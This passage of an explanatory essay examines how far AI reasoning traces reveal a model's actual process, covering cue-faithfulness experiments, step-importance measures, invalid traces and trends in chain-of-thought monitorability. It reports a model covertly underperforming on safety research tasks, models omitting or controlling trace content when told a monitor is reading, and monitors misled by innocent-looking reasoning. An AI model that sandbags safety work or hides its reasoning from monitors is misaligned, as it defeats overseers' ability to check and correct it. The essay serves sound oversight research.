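Zaman and Srivastava, who regard most of these omissions as incomplete reporting, argue that a model whose reasoning did reflect the cue should mention it at least occasionally. They therefore sampled 128 responses to each question and measured how likely it was that at least one of k responses would mention the cue. They call this faithful@k. If n responses switch to the cued answer and c of them mention the cue, then for one question

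faithful@k = 1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. The reported figure is the average over all questions.

Gemma-3-4b-it reached almost 0.9 at k = 16 when the cue was a professor's opinion, while two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. Larger values of k made little difference in these three models when the cue was hidden in metadata or in black squares that marked the suggested option.

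Faithful@k rises quickly with k even when mentions are rare. If 4 of 20 switched responses mention the cue, faithful@1 is 0.20 and faithful@5 is 0.72, but a reader who sees one trace still has only a 20 per cent chance of learning about the cue. A high faithful@k shows that the model can mention the cue, but it doesn't make any one trace more complete. It also doesn't show that a longer trace would have included the cue, because the method draws more traces instead of lengthening them.

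Zaman and Srivastava argue that the difference between cues is evidence against luck, because random mentions would increase with k for every cue. But a very low rate of random mentions also gives a nearly flat curve. If one response in 1,000 mentions the metadata, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses is 1.6 per cent.

Their other argument uses causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cue between two routes. The cue can act on the answer directly, or it can change the trace, which then changes the answer. Let x be the plain question, x_h the question with the cue, c the trace written without the cue, c_h the trace written with it, and p the probability of the cued answer. (Here c stands for a trace, not a count.) Then

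direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)

To measure the indirect effect, the model is given the plain divisibility question with a trace written under the professor's influence. If this makes the answer 67 more likely, the trace carries some of the influence, even if it never mentions the professor. Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect of the professor's opinion for all three small models on all three sets of questions. When the influence was metadata that gave the answer, the direct effect was usually larger.

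This shows that the trace can affect the answer, but not that the model originally used the trace to choose it. If the model reached 67 immediately and then wrote an argument for it, adding that argument to the plain question would also make 67 more likely. The effect would be especially strong if the argument ended by stating 67, since models often copy an answer from the last line.

The judge in this study was also weak. Only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones. The researchers repeated their comparison with other faithfulness tests on traces that contained none of the cue's words, and reached the same conclusions.

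### Reasoning that a cue nudges

A cue might also influence an answer by slightly changing many of the choices a model makes as it writes. Suppose that in the divisibility trace, the model normally writes the doubt at step 4 in 80 per cent of attempts, but in only 50 per cent when the professor has suggested 67. More of its traces would then end at 67, although the model might have written every sentence in them without the cue. The calculation would still help produce the answer, but the cue would make the model less likely to correct it.

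On this account, models leave cues out because mentioning them isn't useful. Writing a step such as "there are 16 multiples of 6" gives the model a result it can use later, but repeating the professor's opinion adds nothing when a short prompt already contains it. Leaving the cue out would therefore not require any intention to hide it.

An investigator can test for a cue's influence by taking the beginning of a reasoning trace produced with the cue, placing it after the same question without the cue, and having the model continue it many times. In a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1, the cued answer generally becomes more likely as the transplanted portion gets longer. This suggests that the cue's influence builds up gradually, which is hard to detect by reading the trace. In informal trials, stronger models often accepted the flawed trace even though they could answer the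 question themselves.

Nudging fits cases like the stalled calculation at 67 better than the abrupt switches in Anthropic's reward experiment, where the model had already reached the right answer and abandoned it without giving an argument. A cue can nudge a sentence only if the model can work out, without writing anything down, which answer the cue favours.

### Cues that take work to understand

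METR tested that limit by making the cues harder. One of its 131 cues, a record of a software change, gave the expected answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR classed a cue as requiring written reasoning if the model could almost never work out the cue's answer without reasoning.

The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. The questions were mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and the model had failed each one in all ten attempts without a cue. A correct answer with the cue was therefore almost certainly due to the cue.

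Among 21,272 traces with cues that required reasoning, METR found only three that may have neither mentioned the cue nor shown the main steps of working it out. Many traces showed the calculation without saying that it came from a cue, so the models still did poorly under Anthropic's stricter rule. Seeing the calculation is often enough to find out what the model did.

METR then gave o3 the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the cue, and asked whether the model had solved the problem or used a clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the traces that used a cue and 96.2 per cent of those that didn't. It still identified about 99 per cent of the traces that used a cue when the cue was easy enough for the model to understand without reasoning. A trace may therefore show that something other than the stated problem produced the answer, even if it never mentions the cue.

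These rates may not carry over to ordinary use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of the cues more than 85 per cent of the time, so METR used an unusual prompt that pushed the models to use them. The traces without cues came from easier problems and different prompts, so the detector may have relied on those differences. If only 10 of 1,000 traces used a cue, a detector with these rates would flag about 10 traces correctly and about 38 by mistake.

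Dhoot and colleagues found similar results in newer models. Their harder cues hid the answer in a small calculation, such as (X + D) mod 4. Counting A as 0, X is 23 and D is 3. Their sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and 2 stands for option C. For most models, the rate of following such a cue without showing the calculation fell close to chance. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed the cues often, but almost always wrote out the calculation.

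The researchers can't tell whether the other models were unable to work out the cues silently or simply less inclined to follow a cue they had to reason about. They also found that models usually wrote out the calculation even when they didn't need to. The need to write it out therefore only partly explains why models do so, and training could change their habit of doing it when the task doesn't require it.

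### What an omitted cue implies

Suppose the model answers 51 to the plain divisibility question but 67 when the professor suggests 67. The trace for the second answer stops at step 3 and never mentions the professor. At least three explanations fit. The model may have chosen 67 as soon as it read the suggestion, then written a calculation to support it. It may have calculated 67 but been less likely to notice the mistake because of the suggestion. Or it may have made the mistake by chance. The trace would omit the professor in all three cases, so the omission raises the possibility that the conclusion came before the argument but doesn't prove it.

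Evidence from inside models suggests that they choose early in at least some cases. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports Mirtaheri and Belkin's finding that, before a model had written any of its trace, probes could predict whether it would use a cue. These predictions were as accurate as those of a monitor that read the whole trace, and probes applied after the trace did better than the monitor. But a choice that was predictable before the trace might still have changed, as with the pre-committed answers that Cox and colleagues overturned.

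An investigator can separate these explanations by combining the hint test with earlier checks. Repeating the question without the hint shows how often the model answers 67 by chance. Forcing an answer to the hinted question before any reasoning shows whether the model already tends to answer 67. If it does, and it still answers 67 after the investigator replaces its trace with the correct calculation up to step 5, the written reasoning probably had little effect on the answer. If the early answers are mostly 51, or show no clear pattern, and shift to 67 only as the trace develops, the hint more likely affected the answer through the reasoning.

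## Judge how much a readable trace can prove

Most people who read a trace can't run any of these tests, because they have only one piece of text and can't repeat the question, cut the trace short or look inside the model. If the text is a full trace, they can list the candidate answers in order, check the calculations and see whether the final answer matches the last result. They can only infer from the wording which steps affected the answer and when the answer became fixed.

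### Steps that look important

Du and colleagues tested whether the wording shows which steps matter. They defined the importance of a step as its advantage:

advantage = P(same final answer | trace including the step) - P(same final answer | trace before the step)

P is the probability that the model ends with its original answer. The researchers estimated it from their 50 continuations at each step, then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone.

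Fifty continuations give only a rough estimate of the probability. When the true probability is near 50 per cent, the difference between two neighbouring estimates has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so many steps in a trace of several hundred would seem important by chance. To avoid this, the researchers looked for places where the probability moved from one stable level to another, so that they could pool the estimates on each side. With ten steps on each side, the standard error falls to about 3 points. They called a step consequential if it was at least 95 per cent likely to have moved the probability by more than 10 points.

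Consequential steps were fairly rare, but a step's type gave some indication of whether it was consequential. Steps that dealt with uncertainty were among the most likely to be consequential in right answers, while in wrong answers the consequential step was most often the one that stated the final answer. Almost every response to the hard AIME problems contained at least one consequential step, but fewer responses to grade-school problems did.

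The more capable judges did better than a baseline based only on how common consequential steps are, but they fell well short of the noise ceiling, the best score possible given sampling error in the measurements. A model trained specifically for the task came close to the ceiling on responses that ended in a wrong answer, but it recovered only a small part of the available information on responses that ended in a right answer.

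One likely reason for this difference is that a wrong answer often has a visible cause, such as a misplaced sign. In a right answer, the importance of a step depends on what the model would have done without it, and the text doesn't record that. Step 4 of the divisibility trace, the doubt about "not both", reads the same however much it contributed. If the model would have reached 51 from step 3 in 95 per cent of continuations without the doubt, because it nearly always fixes the problem anyway, the doubt can add at most 5 percentage points. If it would have reached 51 in only 30 per cent, the doubt can add up to 70.

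Advantage also captures only a narrow kind of importance. A step can be essential to the argument and have an advantage of zero, because the model would have written an equivalent step in any continuation. A judge loses points for marking such a step as important, even though the argument depends on it. The results come from Qwen3 models with at most 8 billion parameters working on mathematics, so judges might do better or worse on traces from larger models.

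### Right answers with invalid steps

Readers who can't tell which steps mattered may still be able to tell whether the steps are valid. Ordinary language makes this hard to check automatically, so *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* uses iGSM, a set of artificial word problems for which software knows every quantity and how each depends on the others. The researchers trained small models, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on these problems. Each sentence of a trace defines one quantity, and a program checks four things:

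1. The trace uses only names that it has already defined.
2. Each definition uses exactly the quantities that the problem requires.
3. The arithmetic is right. All of it is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23.
4. The trace ends by defining the quantity in the question.

In one problem, each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (parts of the intestine), and each salt marsh has 21 manatees. The number of organs per manatee is 21 + 18 = 39, or 16 modulo 23. A trace could mistakenly add the number of manatees, also 21, to the number of ilea and still get 16. It would pass the arithmetic check and fail only the second one, so a reader who only redid the sum would miss the mistake.

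The models trained on problems that needed up to 15 operations. On problems of this length, right answers nearly always came with valid traces. The model answered 58 per cent of the hardest test problems correctly, but 31.6 per cent of those right answers had invalid traces. In 100 such problems, there would be about 40 right answers with a valid trace and 18 with an invalid one. More than half of these invalid traces failed only the check of which quantities the steps used.

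Some of the 18 could be lucky, since always answering 0 would be right about 15 per cent of the time. But the program doesn't check whether a step adds or multiplies, so it passes some traces that a careful reader would reject.

The researchers also trained some models on traces from unrelated problems and others on traces with some tokens shuffled. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

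| Training traces | 15 or fewer operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| From unrelated problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| 10 per cent shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |

Models trained on shuffled or unrelated traces never produced a valid trace. Those trained on unrelated traces still solved nearly every problem of up to four operations while writing out the working for a different problem, so the content of the trace contributed nothing on easy questions. At 15 operations, they did little better than always answering 0. The invalid shuffled traces are weaker evidence, because they kept most of their content and the program that checks traces is strict about form.

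DeepSeek-R1 has more than 5,000 times as many parameters as these models, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a model like that. The researchers also point out that an invalid trace doesn't show that the model did no useful reasoning internally. A reader should check where each number comes from as well as the arithmetic. In step 5 of the divisibility trace, 83 - 32 = 51 is easy to confirm, but the step is right only because the multiples of 6 must be removed from both groups.

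### Identifying a single unfaithful trace

Every step in a trace can be valid even though the trace misrepresents how the model reached its answer. FaithCoT-Bench tests whether detectors can recognise this in individual traces. Experts labelled more than 1,000 traces from four models in four subject areas and judged over 300 unfaithful. The researchers then compared 11 detection methods. Some altered the trace and checked whether the answer changed, some used the model's token probabilities, and others asked a language model to judge the text. Detection was harder in subjects that require a lot of knowledge and for traces from more advanced models.

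Accuracy alone can make a detector look better than it is. If 30 per cent of traces are unfaithful, a detector that labels every trace faithful is 70 per cent accurate but detects none of the unfaithful ones.

The labels are also limited because they are expert judgements, not measurements of the model's computation. If a model settled on an answer early and then wrote a flawless derivation, an expert could easily label the trace faithful, and a judge model that made the same mistake would be scored as correct. A high score on such a benchmark would therefore show that a detector agrees with careful readers, who may make the same mistakes.

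### How fluent reasoning hides an unfinished process

A model can easily write that it is verifying an answer without checking it. Suppose step 6 of the divisibility trace read, "Let me verify. All the multiples of 2 and 3 are accounted for, so 51 is correct." Unlike the original step 6, this could not have exposed a wrong total. Such a passage is evidence for the answer only if its wording would have been different had the answer been wrong.

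Alternatives that the text leaves out are harder to notice. A trace that cites a cough and a fever as evidence of pneumonia and never mentions heart failure may read as smoothly as one that includes reasons for ruling heart failure out. The best protection is to list the plausible answers before reading the trace, then check which of them it covers.

A trace can also leave out a decision. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's findings about its model. On coding tasks presented as safety research, the model met about 10 per cent of the hidden marking criteria, compared with about 16 per cent on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. OpenAI's researchers had first noticed the problem in real work, where the model added unnecessary requirements and abandoned working solutions. In most of those sessions, the trace contained no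 obvious decision to do worse, and one of the researchers said they had no evidence that the behaviour was strategic. The researchers found the gap by comparing results on matched tasks, and reading the traces one at a time would probably not have revealed it.

A plausible reason can also stop a reader from looking for another. The reason may be true and relevant but not what led the model to its answer, as when a model argues at length for an answer it took from a hidden cue. Models that monitor other models seem to face a similar problem. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a security simulation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, in which a monitor missed more violations when it saw the full reasoning as well as the actions. According to the article, the cause is unknown.

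### When traces help a monitor

Other evidence favours reading the trace. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that saw only a model's actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read its reasoning. Longer traces were also easier to monitor. Exame describes tests presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in which reading the trace exposed problems that a monitor had missed when it saw only the actions.

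These results are consistent with the simulation. A trace helps when it reveals something the actions don't, such as the purpose of a harmless-looking command, but does harm when it gives an innocent explanation for an action that should have raised suspicion by itself. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

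A monitor could reduce the risk by judging the actions first and reading the reasoning afterwards. The reasoning could then add a concern but not remove one. This would probably produce more false alarms, because some odd actions have innocent explanations. A trace that states an improper reason is much better evidence than one that gives no such reason, since there are many ways for a reason to be missing.

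### Why the written record may shrink

All of this assumes that the model writes down much of its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that this may not last. It describes reading traces as a promising safety method that developers could weaken by how they choose to build and train models.

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Researchers can measure it directly by giving a monitor cases of known misbehaviour and counting how many it catches. They also track how much a model can work out without writing and how well it can follow instructions about what its trace contains, because both abilities could make misbehaviour harder to catch. A rise in either ability is only indirect evidence that monitors catch less.

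#### What models can do without writing

Researchers measure unwritten reasoning by making a model answer immediately and rating the problems it solves by how long a person would need. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, says that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model AISI had seen solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

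*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds something similar on a wider range of tasks. It estimates that, without written reasoning, the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take probably 15 to 40 minutes, though anything from 8 minutes to an hour is possible. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly everything in the test. The same group had predicted, from data up to April 2026, about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The middle of their new range is years ahead of that forecast.

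#### What models can do with the trace

Models' control over their traces has also risen quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their traces. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives later OpenAI figures for traces of about 1,000 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions to modify its reasoning in 1.7 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9 per cent. When researchers told Astra that a monitor was reading its trace, it sometimes wrote much less.

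AISI also found that newer models are better at leaving out content when told to, 凤凰网科技 reports. But they still have difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often models leave out content in ordinary use, without explicit instructions.

#### Causes and direct evidence

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied what affects the two proxies, reasoning without writing and control over the trace. Models reasoned better without writing when initial training had made them better at predicting text, and some architecture changes had the same effect. This makes sense, because a model that can do more computation before each token has less need to write down intermediate results. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over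 the trace. Pachocki and colleagues call the proxies imperfect, but conclude that together they suggest models become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

The proxies are less closely linked to actual monitoring than this conclusion might suggest. According to the Russian business outlet Инк, models with more control over their traces were no better at getting past a monitor in some of OpenAI's tests. Инк also describes a commercial reason for shorter traces, which is that long ones take more computing power. A smaller model that reasons at length is easier to monitor than a larger one that writes little, and can sometimes match its performance.

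More direct evidence about monitoring points the same way. OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind has acknowledged a similar decline in Gemini 4 Argon. In AISI's report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or that takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

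#### Answers settled before the first line

A model that can work out more without writing it down can settle more before its text begins. A model that immediately solves 40-minute competition problems could almost certainly answer the divisibility question before step 1. It might still write all seven steps, including the 67 and the "Wait", exactly as they appear now.

A model that can reason without writing out its steps doesn't necessarily do so on a particular question. Dhoot and colleagues found that models usually wrote out a calculation even when they didn't need to. But a reader used to have some reason to trust a trace on a hard problem, as with METR's harder cues, because the model couldn't have solved it without writing out its reasoning. As models get better at unwritten reasoning, fewer problems will require a written trace, and a reader can't tell from the trace whether a given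 problem does.

### What a careful reader may write

The safest verbs for describing a trace are ones like "states", "replaces" and "recalculates", because anyone can check them against the text. "Realised", "considered" and "decided" describe the model, so they need evidence from outside the text. The examples below use the divisibility question.

| What the reader has | Justified | Unjustified |
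|---|---|---|
| A trace that gives 67, then 51 | "The trace replaces 67 with 51 after pointing out that the question says 'not both'." | "The model believed 67 until it noticed its mistake." |
| Two checks that give 51 again | "Two further calculations in the trace give 51, and both are correct." | "The model would have caught an error." |
| A "Wait" followed by the same answer | "The text raises a doubt and keeps its answer." | "The model seriously considered another answer." |
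| The right answer after an invalid step | "The answer is right, but the steps don't establish it." | "The model guessed." |
| A trace that never mentions the professor's suggestion | "The trace doesn't mention the suggestion." | "The suggestion had no influence." |
| A summary that mentions only 51 | "The summary gives one valid route to 51." | "The model found 51 at the first attempt." |
| An answer with no visible reasoning | "The response shows no reasoning." | "The model answered without reasoning." |

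The justified sentences can still be useful. If the calculations in a trace are correct and use the right quantities, the reader can accept 51 because the argument supports it, however the model found it. This works for mathematics, where the text can contain the whole proof. It works less well for a medical diagnosis or a forecast, where the answer depends partly on how the model weighed the evidence, which the reader can't redo from the text.

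A reader can also report a suspicion, as long as they keep it separate from what they observed. For example, they could write, "The trace contains an argument for 67 but no mention that the professor suggested it. The suggestion may have influenced the answer, and asking the question several times without it would help show whether it did."
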